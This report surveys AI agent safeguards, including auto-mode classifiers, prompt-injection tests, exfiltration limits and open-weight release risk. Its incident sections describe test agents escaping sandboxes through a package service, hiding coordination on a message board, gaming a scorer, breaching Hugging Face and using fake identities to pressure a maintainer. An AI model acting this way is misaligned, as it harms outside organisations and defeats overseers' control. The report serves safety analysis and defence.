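Meta hopes that oversight agents will eventually be able to give the approvals its rule requires, because stopping to ask a person is impractical for agents that run in the background. Anthropic moved in this direction in August 2026, when it made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans for individuals and small teams. A classifier checks each action before it runs and tries to block those that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

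Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the study, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the classifier disagreed, and subtraction gives the remaining figures.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both approvals would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode stopped alone. A person who reviewed only the few doubtful cases might add more than six, but the study did not test this. A classifier that blocked everything would catch 100%, so a catch rate means little without a false alarm rate.

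Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode, possibly to suit the task. Another limitation is that a model graded the sessions.

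None of these comparisons isolates prompt injection, but Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test it separately. Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

Zero in 720 attempts is a good result, but the true rate could still be above zero. By a common rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit on that rate is three divided by the number of attempts, or 0.4%. This assumes that the attempts are independent, and ten runs of the same scenario are unlikely to be. Counting each of the 72 scenarios only once raises the limit to about 4%.

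The result also shows little about how much auto mode itself helps. Even with permission checks bypassed and no additional safeguards, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks left to prevent. The effect of a similar safeguard is easier to see in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where 19.03% of the attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's own automatic review, a reduction of about 70%. OpenAI released a newer version of that review after the test.

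A bigger limitation is that the attacks had been optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, whereas a real attacker can tune an attack to the model in use. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve actions all day, but he wants more independent confirmation that it resists injection. He doubts it could catch a malicious software package presented as an ordinary step in running a project's tests. Less than three weeks later, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode which Rehberger says works 80% of the time. This and the 0 in 720 result can both be true, because Rehberger's attack was designed to beat auto mode, unlike the earlier ones.

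Anthropic itself says that auto mode does not eliminate risk, and it still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Blocking the route out

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode limits outbound requests with fixed rules, so it doesn't rely on a person or machine recognising a bad request. The optional setting began rolling out to personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, web browsing uses only stored copies of pages, so ChatGPT can't pass data to an attacker's server by visiting it. The setting also turns off agent mode, deep research and file downloads, and restricts images from the web.

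Lockdown Mode aims to stop the last step of a data theft, which is sending the data out. An injection can still reach the model, perhaps in a file that the user uploads, and make an answer wrong. Willison likes this approach because clever wording can fool a model but has no effect on a blocked connection. He also infers that ChatGPT's ordinary settings do not robustly protect against a determined attacker.

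NVIDIA's security testers reached a similar view after six months of attacking AI agents. In *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, they report routinely getting past both written instructions to the model and second models acting as judges. They recommend blocking outbound connections by default, with controls that the agent can't alter. NVIDIA has some commercial interest, since it makes one of the isolation tools it suggests, but the advice doesn't depend on using that tool.

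Fixed rules fail when they contain a gap, as Salesforce's list of permitted domains did. The web tool in Anthropic's Claude chat product had a similar problem. It could open only addresses the user had typed, search results, and links on pages it had already opened. In July 2026, Willison described how the researcher Ayush Paul had used the rule allowing those links to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic removed that rule, which blocked the method regardless of how an attacker worded the request. A classifier that misses an attack is harder to fix, because retraining it on one version of the attack may not help with the next.

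Lockdown Mode removes features that many people use ChatGPT for, and OpenAI says it is not intended for everyone. Users can switch it off for a single chat, which brings back some of the problems of human approval. In workplaces with centrally managed accounts, it does not automatically disable every connected app, so administrators have to judge which ones could send data out. It also does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so a firm that used Codex as its overnight coding assistant would have to restrict outbound connections itself.

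## What changes when a model's weights are published?

Human approval, classifiers and blocked connections work only if whoever runs the system wants them there. Some people who download a model's published weights will not want these safeguards. They can also choose the model's tools, give it any credentials they hold and leave it working unsupervised for days. Publishing therefore affects nearly every other feature at once. It is also irreversible, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

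### Which safeguards survive a download

A company that hosts its own model can watch how people use it, ban accounts, fix faults and shut the model down. Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that a developer loses these powers over any downloaded copy. The safeguards inside the model remain in the copy, but they are easier to defeat.

| Safeguard | While the developer hosts the model | After someone downloads the weights |
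|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The developer can look for patterns of abuse | The developer sees nothing |
| User checks | The developer can ask who the user is | Anyone can use a copy |
| Revocation | The developer can close an account or withdraw the model | Copies keep working |
| Updates | A fix reaches every user | A fix reaches only those who install it |
| Filters on requests and answers | Users can't switch them off | Whoever runs the model can remove them |
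| Safety training | Users can try to get round it with clever prompts | Users can also train it away |
| Training-data filtering | The model lacks the filtered knowledge | The model still lacks it, unless someone supplies it |

Safety training is cheap to remove. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid it in a large Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that further training on ordinary, harmless data can also unintentionally weaken a model's refusals. Most attackers don't need the skill to remove safety training themselves, because one competent team can do it and upload the modified model for everyone else.

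Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is harder to undo than safeguards added after training, because it leaves no hidden skills to bring back. Tse and colleagues call it one of the most durable defences available, citing studies in which filtered models resisted harmful fine-tuning far better than models with those later safeguards. However, a filtered model can still use information it is given, so with a web browser, or with the missing papers pasted into its context, it may be able to do what the filter was supposed to prevent.

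Some companies let customers fine-tune closed models that they host, and customers have used this to remove safeguards from these models too. Unlike a developer that has published a model's weights, the host has a chance of noticing and can cut those customers off.

### Why an acceptable capability can become unacceptable

In another invented example, 1,000 people a year try to use a hosted model for a particular crime, and the host stops 900 of them. The model is good enough for 10% of the other 100 to succeed, so there are 10 successful crimes. If the weights were public, nobody would stop the 900, and perhaps another 1,000 people would try because they had no account to lose. At the same 10% success rate, 200 of the 2,000 would succeed. The table compares this with a weaker model that gives each unblocked attempt a 1% chance of success.

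| Successful crimes a year | Hosted | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model (1%) | 1 | 20 |
| Stronger model (10%) | 10 | 200 |

The same improvement in the model adds 9 crimes a year when the model is hosted and 180 when its weights are published. The difference, 171 crimes a year, is the interaction between capability and openness (200 − 10 − 20 + 1). To do no more harm than the stronger model does when hosted, an open model would have to give each attempt no more than a 0.5% chance of success, a twentieth of the level that was acceptable before.

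That factor of 20 depends on how good the host's safeguards are, so publication makes the most difference for companies that police their models well. If the host stopped only half of the attempts and publication attracted nobody new, the factor would be 2.

### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai

Tse and colleagues make a similar case for lower thresholds without putting numbers on it. Their framework comes from Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, and Z.ai, a Chinese developer of open models. If a closed model crosses a misuse threshold at some level of capability, they would treat an open model as having crossed it at a lower one. They base this on four dimensions:

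- **Deployment environment:** where a model runs and under what constraints. For open weights this could be almost anywhere, with no central oversight.
- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm. Tse and colleagues divide human users into four groups, from ordinary people with off-the-shelf tools to organisations with resources like the developer's own. Publication reaches all four at once.
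- **Enabling capability:** for an open model, this means the most that a well-resourced group could get out of the weights by training them further, which may be well above what the released version can do.
- **Societal resilience:** how well a society can withstand harm and recover from it.

The first three factors determine the exposure, and the fourth determines how much of it a society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when exposure exceeds resilience, so one that is too dangerous today might be acceptable after defenders have patched their systems. But a developer can't restrict published weights to well-prepared countries.

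Tse and colleagues want reviewers to make a single judgement of all four dimensions rather than test each one separately. This suits features that interact, but two careful reviewers could disagree about the same model and have no obvious way to settle the disagreement.

The judgement places a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even if someone removes the safeguards, so the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict or stage the release, for example by offering hosted access or giving only vetted researchers the weights. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. A closed model in the yellow zone could go on general sale with closer monitoring and stricter user checks, but these measures don't work on a downloaded copy. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, only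 outside measures remain, such as action by the websites that distribute it.

Developers should also re-test a model whenever they materially change its training data, later training methods, architecture, tool use, agent abilities, or form of release. This is a sensible way to address the habit of approving features one at a time, because adding a tool would reopen the assessment. But it binds only the developer. A stranger who downloads the model and connects it to a command line and a stolen password makes a much bigger change, and nobody will re-test the model after that.

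### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but did not publish the weights until 28 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai delayed the release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Selected security partners had access first, in controlled settings. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told the Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

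Tse and colleagues present the release as an example of their approach. Z.ai helped write the framework, so the company is describing its own conduct. Z.ai also stated the length of the delay at the start, which makes the two weeks look more like a schedule than a test the model could fail. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by Thinking Machines, an American developer of open models, sets a stricter standard, under which each stage should widen access only when the evidence supports it. Even so, the delay gave the partners some time to look for weaknesses before everyone else could.

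Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used GLM-5.3 after publication. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that the licence adds one condition, that organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion need a safety review before offering the model to others as a service. This might improve safeguards at a few very large hosts, but it would not stop a criminal from misusing a private copy.

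### OpenAI's worst-case test

Testing how often an open model refuses harmful requests reveals little about what an attacker could do after modifying it. Before publishing its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried modifying the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, itself. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), which describes this work, assumes an attacker with machine-learning expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing, though not enough to build such a model from scratch.

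OpenAI researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced refusals to almost zero without damaging its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to browse the web while it worked. The training material included laboratory protocols into which another OpenAI model, o3, had deliberately inserted mistakes for gpt-oss to find. For hacking, they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver exploits a security weakness to find a hidden piece of text. The model had a command line, security tools and a web browser.

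In both areas they compared the results with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High" risk. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help towards making known threats. For biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what an attacker might get by jailbreaking the model or splitting up requests. They also compared the biology results with the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

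The modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. It was generally the strongest of the open models, although some differences were within the margin of error. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in protocols. On four other tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with browsing.

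The hacking results barely changed. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks, none of the models, including o3, completed an attack without hints.

These results fit the earlier point about bottlenecks. Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. Neither change improved hacking much, because the original model had never refused those tasks and the modified one made no attempt to browse 74% of the time. Its general weakness at long tasks held it back. For example, it wasted time on slow commands and gave up too early.

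OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the modified model did not reach High in either area. Wallace and colleagues had not fine-tuned the other open models, so they probably overstated how far gpt-oss was ahead. But they used simple tools and fairly small training datasets, so a better-equipped attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss.

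The study also gives a reason for caution about data filtering. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets roughly in half before training gpt-oss, but the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a comparable model trained without that cut. Reducing the amount of dangerous material in the training data is apparently much less effective than removing all of it.

### Tests of open models in 2026

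Open models have become much better at hacking since then. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June 2026. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), rates its hacking ability as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) without a stated malicious purpose.

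CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a simulated company network. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. The network had no active defenders, so the test shows only that the model can attack small, weakly protected systems once someone gets it inside.

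Neither government test involved changing the weights, which is why CAISI describes its findings on safeguards as a lower bound. Thinking Machines came closer to OpenAI's method with its open models Inkling and Inkling-Small. It trained versions to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on hacking and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks. It found that they gave no more help than existing open models. The company gives no scores. It also doesn't mention training the models to be better at those tasks, so its test seems milder than OpenAI's.

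GLM-5.3 suggests that a worst-case test could miss large gains from further training. It has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every improvement to later training. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits, compared with 24.4 for GLM-5.2. Z.ai says that hacking ability grew faster than it expected. The weights of GLM-5.2 were already public, so a group with similar skill and resources could have attempted the same kind of training in private. One failed attempt to make a model more dangerous, such as OpenAI's extra training that hardly improved gpt-oss at hacking, is therefore weak evidence that a better attempt would also fail.

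### The marginal-risk argument

Thinking Machines decided to publish Inkling largely because people could already download models that were at least as capable in dangerous areas. An attacker who has one of those models gains little from another that is no better. Withholding Inkling would therefore protect almost nobody, and it would deprive everyone who has a legitimate use for the model.

Some of those uses are defensive. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July intrusion by OpenAI's models, after guardrails had prevented American frontier models from helping. Defenders can run an open model on their own machines, so they don't have to send sensitive evidence to another company. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* says Z.ai has documented 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the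 Linux kernel. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* cautions that these are Z.ai's own results and not an independent certification.

Researchers need weights for work they can't do through a chat window, such as studying how a model represents a request internally. Thinking Machines says open weights let researchers show how shallow refusal training is. Developers can also adapt open models to languages that large companies neglect. A staged release would preserve some of these benefits, although researchers outside the chosen group would have to wait.

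The marginal-risk argument depends heavily on the baseline. By Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 is well behind the closed models Claude Fable 5 (78.0) and GPT-5.6 Sol (76.5) on ExploitBench. That gap may understate the risk GLM-5.3 adds, because attackers can't download the closed models, and the public versions come with safeguards. In the Kimi K3 tests, CAISI and AISI turned off the system-level safeguards on American models to measure their full ability, so those scores are a poor guide to what a criminal with an ordinary account could do.

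Tse and colleagues recommend the heaviest checks for open models that exceed the closed frontier, and lighter ones for those well below it. This saves effort on weak models. But the same model could later qualify for lighter checks simply because closed models had improved, unless reviewers also hold it to a fixed limit.

The risk also depends on when the weights are published. In July 2026, AISI described the gap between closed and open models as a chance for defenders to act before comparable hacking abilities became available without the same safeguards. If a developer publishes a model four months before anyone else would have published an equivalent, its marginal risk includes the attacks that the model makes possible in those four months.

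### How small increases accumulate

Suppose reviewers allow any release that adds no more than 10% to the expected harm from the open models already available. If that harm starts at 100 units a year and every release uses the full allowance, it reaches 259 after ten releases and 673 after twenty, even though every reviewer applied the rule correctly.

Ten releases might not take long. The figures in Z.ai's model card show how quickly scores rose over one summer.

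| Open model | Month in 2026 | ExploitBench score | Gain over the previous model | Gain over GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | June | 24.4 | – | – |
| Kimi K3 | July | 32.2 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | August | 54.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |

A reviewer who compared GLM-5.3 only with Kimi K3 would have missed about a quarter of the rise in the benchmark score since June. The jump to GLM-5.3 was still substantial, though a benchmark score doesn't measure harm.

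Wallace and colleagues called the marginal risk of gpt-oss small, but warned that a series of open releases could gradually reach high or critical risk without any single clear jump. They said that developers should consider absolute risk too. Tse and colleagues likewise ask developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend means their threshold should change.

An absolute limit also has problems. Defences improve, so a limit set in 2025 might later block models that can only exploit flaws everyone has since patched. And a company that refuses to make the eleventh release may achieve very little if a competitor publishes something similar a month later. Accumulation is therefore a better argument for a limit shared by all developers than for restraint by one.

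### The dispute over loss of control

Tse and colleagues exclude loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human control, from their analysis of what openness changes. They find no substantial evidence that publishing a model's weights increases this risk compared with keeping them closed, and say they will include it if such evidence appears. Loss of control is still one of the red lines they adopt from an earlier framework, so it could be grounds for suspending a release.

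Toh and Jain don't address the framework directly, but their three-tier scheme for access conflicts with it. In their scheme, a model that can work for long periods with delegated authority, acquire resources or start other agents moves towards the tier whose weights stay private, even if its other capabilities would place it in a lower tier. They argue that autonomy multiplies the consequences of any single misuse or malfunction. Thinking Machines differs in practice. It had Apollo Research test Inkling for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested before publishing the model, but it doesn't claim that openness increases these dangers.

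The lack of evidence offers only limited reassurance, because developers can't observe downloaded copies and would probably miss many failures. Publication may not make a model more likely to escape control, but the developer can no longer pause or repair every copy, so a failure could last longer and do more damage.

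## What happened in 2026 when skilled agents had network access and few safeguards?

Closed models can also act outside their operators' control, even on the developer's own machines. Several did so in 2026 during tests of their hacking ability. Such tests deliberately combine features that most products keep apart. Testers choose a skilled model, switch off safeguards to see everything it can do, and let it work for a long time without supervision. The model's isolation from the internet protects outsiders, but in the cases below it failed, was missing by mistake, or was left out on purpose.

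### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model of similar size on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a given software flaw and retrieve a hidden "flag" as proof. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and to work with other agents. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could download software packages through a service that many of them shared.

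According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents got past the network restrictions on 8 July through a previously unknown flaw in that service. They then found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and copied four private code repositories.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructed the agents' behaviour for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were meant to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found an improvised message board on the package service and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, and many acknowledged in their recorded reasoning that it was outside their task.

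The two accounts differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions online so that they could cheat. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents had found a way to produce correct flags within hours, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. They attacked another company to get around this check, which, as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never set up.

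Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. They warn that these tools were often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

Each feature of the test had an ordinary justification. A shared credential made it simple for agents to download the software packages they needed. Misuse classifiers would have interfered with a test of hacking, and generous time limits showed what the models could do at their best. But switching off safeguards was reasonable only if the test environment stayed isolated, and the package service gave skilled, persistent agents something to attack. OpenAI now warns that agents can combine weaknesses, credentials and permissions into routes that nobody would notice by assessing each one separately.

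### Two months of warning signs

The behaviour began in training. On 8 May, an agent whose task depended on files it couldn't reach tried and failed to get internet access through the package service. Four days later, another agent left a note there asking for a missing file, and others soon found such notes and added their own. On 26 May, agents reached the internet through the service. An internal team noticed some of the messages and the forbidden access at about the same time.

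On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the service. A security alert the next day led staff to the run, where they saw agents using the service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Agent activity overloaded the service on 4 July. Staff investigated the next day, found the administrator-level compromise, then took the service offline and blocked the flaw behind it. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and within a day agents had reached the internet again through a different flaw.

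OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. It says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the message board's significance at the time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the intrusion until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

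OpenAI also says that the monitoring it has since installed, which examines models' recorded reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but staff let the run continue after an alert in June, so an earlier alert in July would have helped only if they had responded differently.

Stopping the June run probably wouldn't have been enough either, because the intrusion came from new runs that started in July. OpenAI would have had to keep all its hacking tests off until it understood how the agents were communicating. This is an inference from the timeline, as OpenAI doesn't say which response would have worked.

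### Tests that were already online

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) names the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal one. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

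A commentator quoted in American Banker's *Anthropic's model breakout another wake-up call for banks* explains that such test environments are meant to let models run without production safeguards. A configuration error there is much more serious than the same error in a product's environment, because fewer other defences remain.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated company networks. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

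In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted, though it says harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

| Feature | Hugging Face intrusion | AISI's live-internet runs |
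|---|---|---|
| Cyber skill | Mainly an internal research model, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Mainly Mythos 5, with GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Reduced safeguards | No production classifiers, system prompts or automatic review | Cyber classifiers off |
| Route to the internet | Unintended, through a shared service | Open by design |
| Long unattended running | Some agents had far more reasoning time than OpenAI's products allow | Many steps without approval or purpose-built live monitoring |
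| Many agents | About 1,200 in contact with one another | Separate runs, but some agents reused accounts and files left by others |

The AISI runs also allow a rough comparison of models under similar conditions. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%), and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs, so access and missing safeguards alone were not enough to produce the behaviour. The percentages are fragile, though, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort and later agents picked up what it had left behind.

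### Which feature could have prevented each case?

Removing the route to the internet is the clearest answer for all three, because an agent can't attack an outside organisation without some connection to it. AISI and Anthropic would have had to configure the network differently. AISI already used finer network controls in its other evaluations, and admits it was too slow to reconsider open access as models improved.

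OpenAI's case was harder because the company thought it had already removed the route. It blocked one path in early July, but the agents found another almost immediately. After the intrusion, OpenAI removed the package service from that research environment. Removing it earlier might well have prevented the attack, though it would have inconvenienced researchers whose agents needed packages. But Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

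Restoring safeguards has the best experimental support. OpenAI built a new test to measure how often a model compromises systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and surrounding software of its Codex product cut this rate to less than 1% of its original level. OpenAI also found that Codex's automatic review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked.

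These results come from the company whose products they favour, and safeguards were outside the scope agreed for Wijk and colleagues. Even if the reduction is real, it might not have prevented the intrusion. Even a very rare behaviour can appear among tens of thousands of agents, and a single agent found the Hugging Face credentials and shared them with the rest.

Another problem with classifiers is that they would have blocked the hacking that ExploitGym is supposed to measure. Clearer instructions would interfere less with that measurement. OpenAI notes that the prompt in the AISI runs named several systems as out of scope but did not tell agents how they could use the internet. AISI lists this omission as a contributing factor, but it is only an inference that a clearer prompt would have stopped Mythos 5.

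Evidence about the other features supports a reduction in risk, but not prevention:

- **Running time:** OpenAI found that agents with more reasoning time were more likely to join the message board. It doesn't identify a limit that would have kept all of them away.
- **Number of agents:** Wijk and colleagues believe that the group achieved things that lone agents probably could not. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Still, individual agents made several of the main breakthroughs, and AISI's most serious case came from one agent.
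- **Cyber skill:** a model too weak to exploit anything would not have broken into Hugging Face, but measuring that skill was the purpose of the test.

The choice of tasks may also help explain the agents' misbehavior. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and some may be impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Removing the impossible tasks might have removed most of the motive to misbehave. AISI also found that errors in its prompts had made some tasks seem unsolvable, but some agents misbehaved even when they had all the instructions they needed.

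Settling these questions would require rerunning the same models with one feature changed at a time. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to be able to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations and test the influence of particular training data by removing it. Wijk and colleagues could not query the internal model.

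### AISI's simulated test of GPT-6 Astra

AISI later studied the same kind of behaviour in simulations, without exposing real people to it. In September 2026, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people will install, more often than earlier OpenAI models in these simulations. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra with its cyber classifiers off completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

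AISI tested both Sol and Astra in a full simulation. If it also gave them the same tasks, tools, time and safeguard settings, the gap of 22.9 percentage points measures the effect of replacing Sol with Astra in that setting. This comparison is very relevant to a firm that automatically gives a new model the old model's permissions.

The results don't show why the rate rose. To complete an attack, an agent must both start one and have the skill to finish it, so Astra could score higher than Sol without attempting more attacks. The results also don't show how much the missing classifiers contributed, because measuring that would take further runs with the classifiers on. The targets were simulated, so 29.2% is not the probability of an attack on a real project.

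OpenAI's own test ranked the models in the opposite order. *GPT-6 Astra* describes the test, which is based on lessons from the Hugging Face incident and gives models difficult or impossible tasks. Without production safeguards, Sol went beyond its authorised targets in 48% of cases and Astra in none.

Both results could be correct, because the tests use different situations. OpenAI also had a strong reason to correct the behaviour seen at Hugging Face, and a model may improve on that problem without improving as much on others. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises OpenAI's launch announcement for omitting less favourable independent findings that appear in the model's system card. Socket is a security vendor, but the criticism is fair, because a buyer who saw only the 0% result would get a badly incomplete picture of how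 Astra tends to behave.

### How organisations responded

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and stopped all use of the internal model by 25 July. Under its new rules, technical controls stop high-risk research workloads from reaching the internet, directly or through another service, except for a cached service for specific needs. Other workloads can get live web access only case by case. If staff receive a serious alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on ways to end a test automatically when nobody responds to an alert.

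These measures mostly address access and supervision. OpenAI is also changing its training because it found that some runs had rewarded agents for cheating and probing their surroundings. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI* coverage, the company considers the intrusion as much a failure of alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend) as of security.

AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access, which used to be the default in this kind of test. It is adding live monitoring that can block actions, as well as checks that tasks can be solved as intended. After the AISI incident and others at the private testing firm Irregular, OpenAI also said it would review how outside organisations test its models, according to CyberScoop.

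The incidents also led companies that had not been involved to tighten their controls. Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026), published in November, reports that several large and mid-sized banks had restricted their agents' credentials and the systems those agents can reach. Some were also limiting how long agents could run and how much work they could do. Banks keep passwords and activity records out of agents' reach, so that an agent can't alter the evidence of its actions, and they isolate test environments from daily operations.

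Banks can make these changes without any cooperation from a model's developer. They can't do much about the model's capability or propensities, so they limit what it can reach and how long it can run. No bank had suffered an incident like the one at Hugging Face, but one source told Reuters that it had discouraged banks from adopting the latest models. Banks are also testing backup processes for work such as fraud detection, because switching off a faulty agent could interrupt it. Reuters relied on unnamed sources, and some of the details, including the limits on running time, come from only one source.

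### Do these tests represent ordinary products?

OpenAI says the settings of its July tests do not reflect its products, and AISI says the same of its runs, which is a good reason not to use the incident rates as estimates for ordinary customers. Even within OpenAI's tests, the 1,200 agents on the message board were a small minority of those launched. AISI knows of no clear sign of similar activity outside testing, and it can't yet say how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

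But companies do run capable models in research environments, sometimes before anyone outside knows the models exist. The people at Hugging Face who had to respond were not part of a test. AISI therefore treats internal research, and other work in which agents have privileged access, as a source of risk in its own right. Attackers could also deliberately combine skilled agents, network access and few safeguards. OpenAI expects criminals to use coordinated groups of agents in the near term, and someone with a capable open-weight model wouldn't need a developer to switch off its safeguards.

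The software firm's overnight coding assistant falls between these cases. It would normally come with production safeguards, and the firm would have little reason to run thousands of copies. But it would start with internet access and working credentials, both of which OpenAI's agents had to find.

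## How can a combination be tested before it is allowed?

The software firm could test its coding assistant before allowing the overnight shift, but it couldn't test every combination of features. Ten features that can each be on or off make 45 pairs, 120 triples and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible configurations. An eleventh feature would double the configurations to 2,048. Many features also have more than two settings. Internet access, for example, can mean reading stored pages, visiting live ones or posting to them.

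### Covering arrays

Software testers have long had the same problem. One of their answers is the covering array, a short list of tests that includes every on/off arrangement of every pair of features (or every triple) at least once. The list can be short because each test covers many pairs at the same time. This array covers all the pairs among the three parts of the lethal trifecta:

| Test | Private data | Untrusted input | Outside contact |
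|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | Off | On | On |
| 3 | On | Off | On |
| 4 | On | On | Off |

Any two columns contain all four possible on/off arrangements, so four tests cover every pair, while testing every combination of settings would take eight. But none of the four has all three features on, so none would reveal the theft from Email-Bot's inbox.

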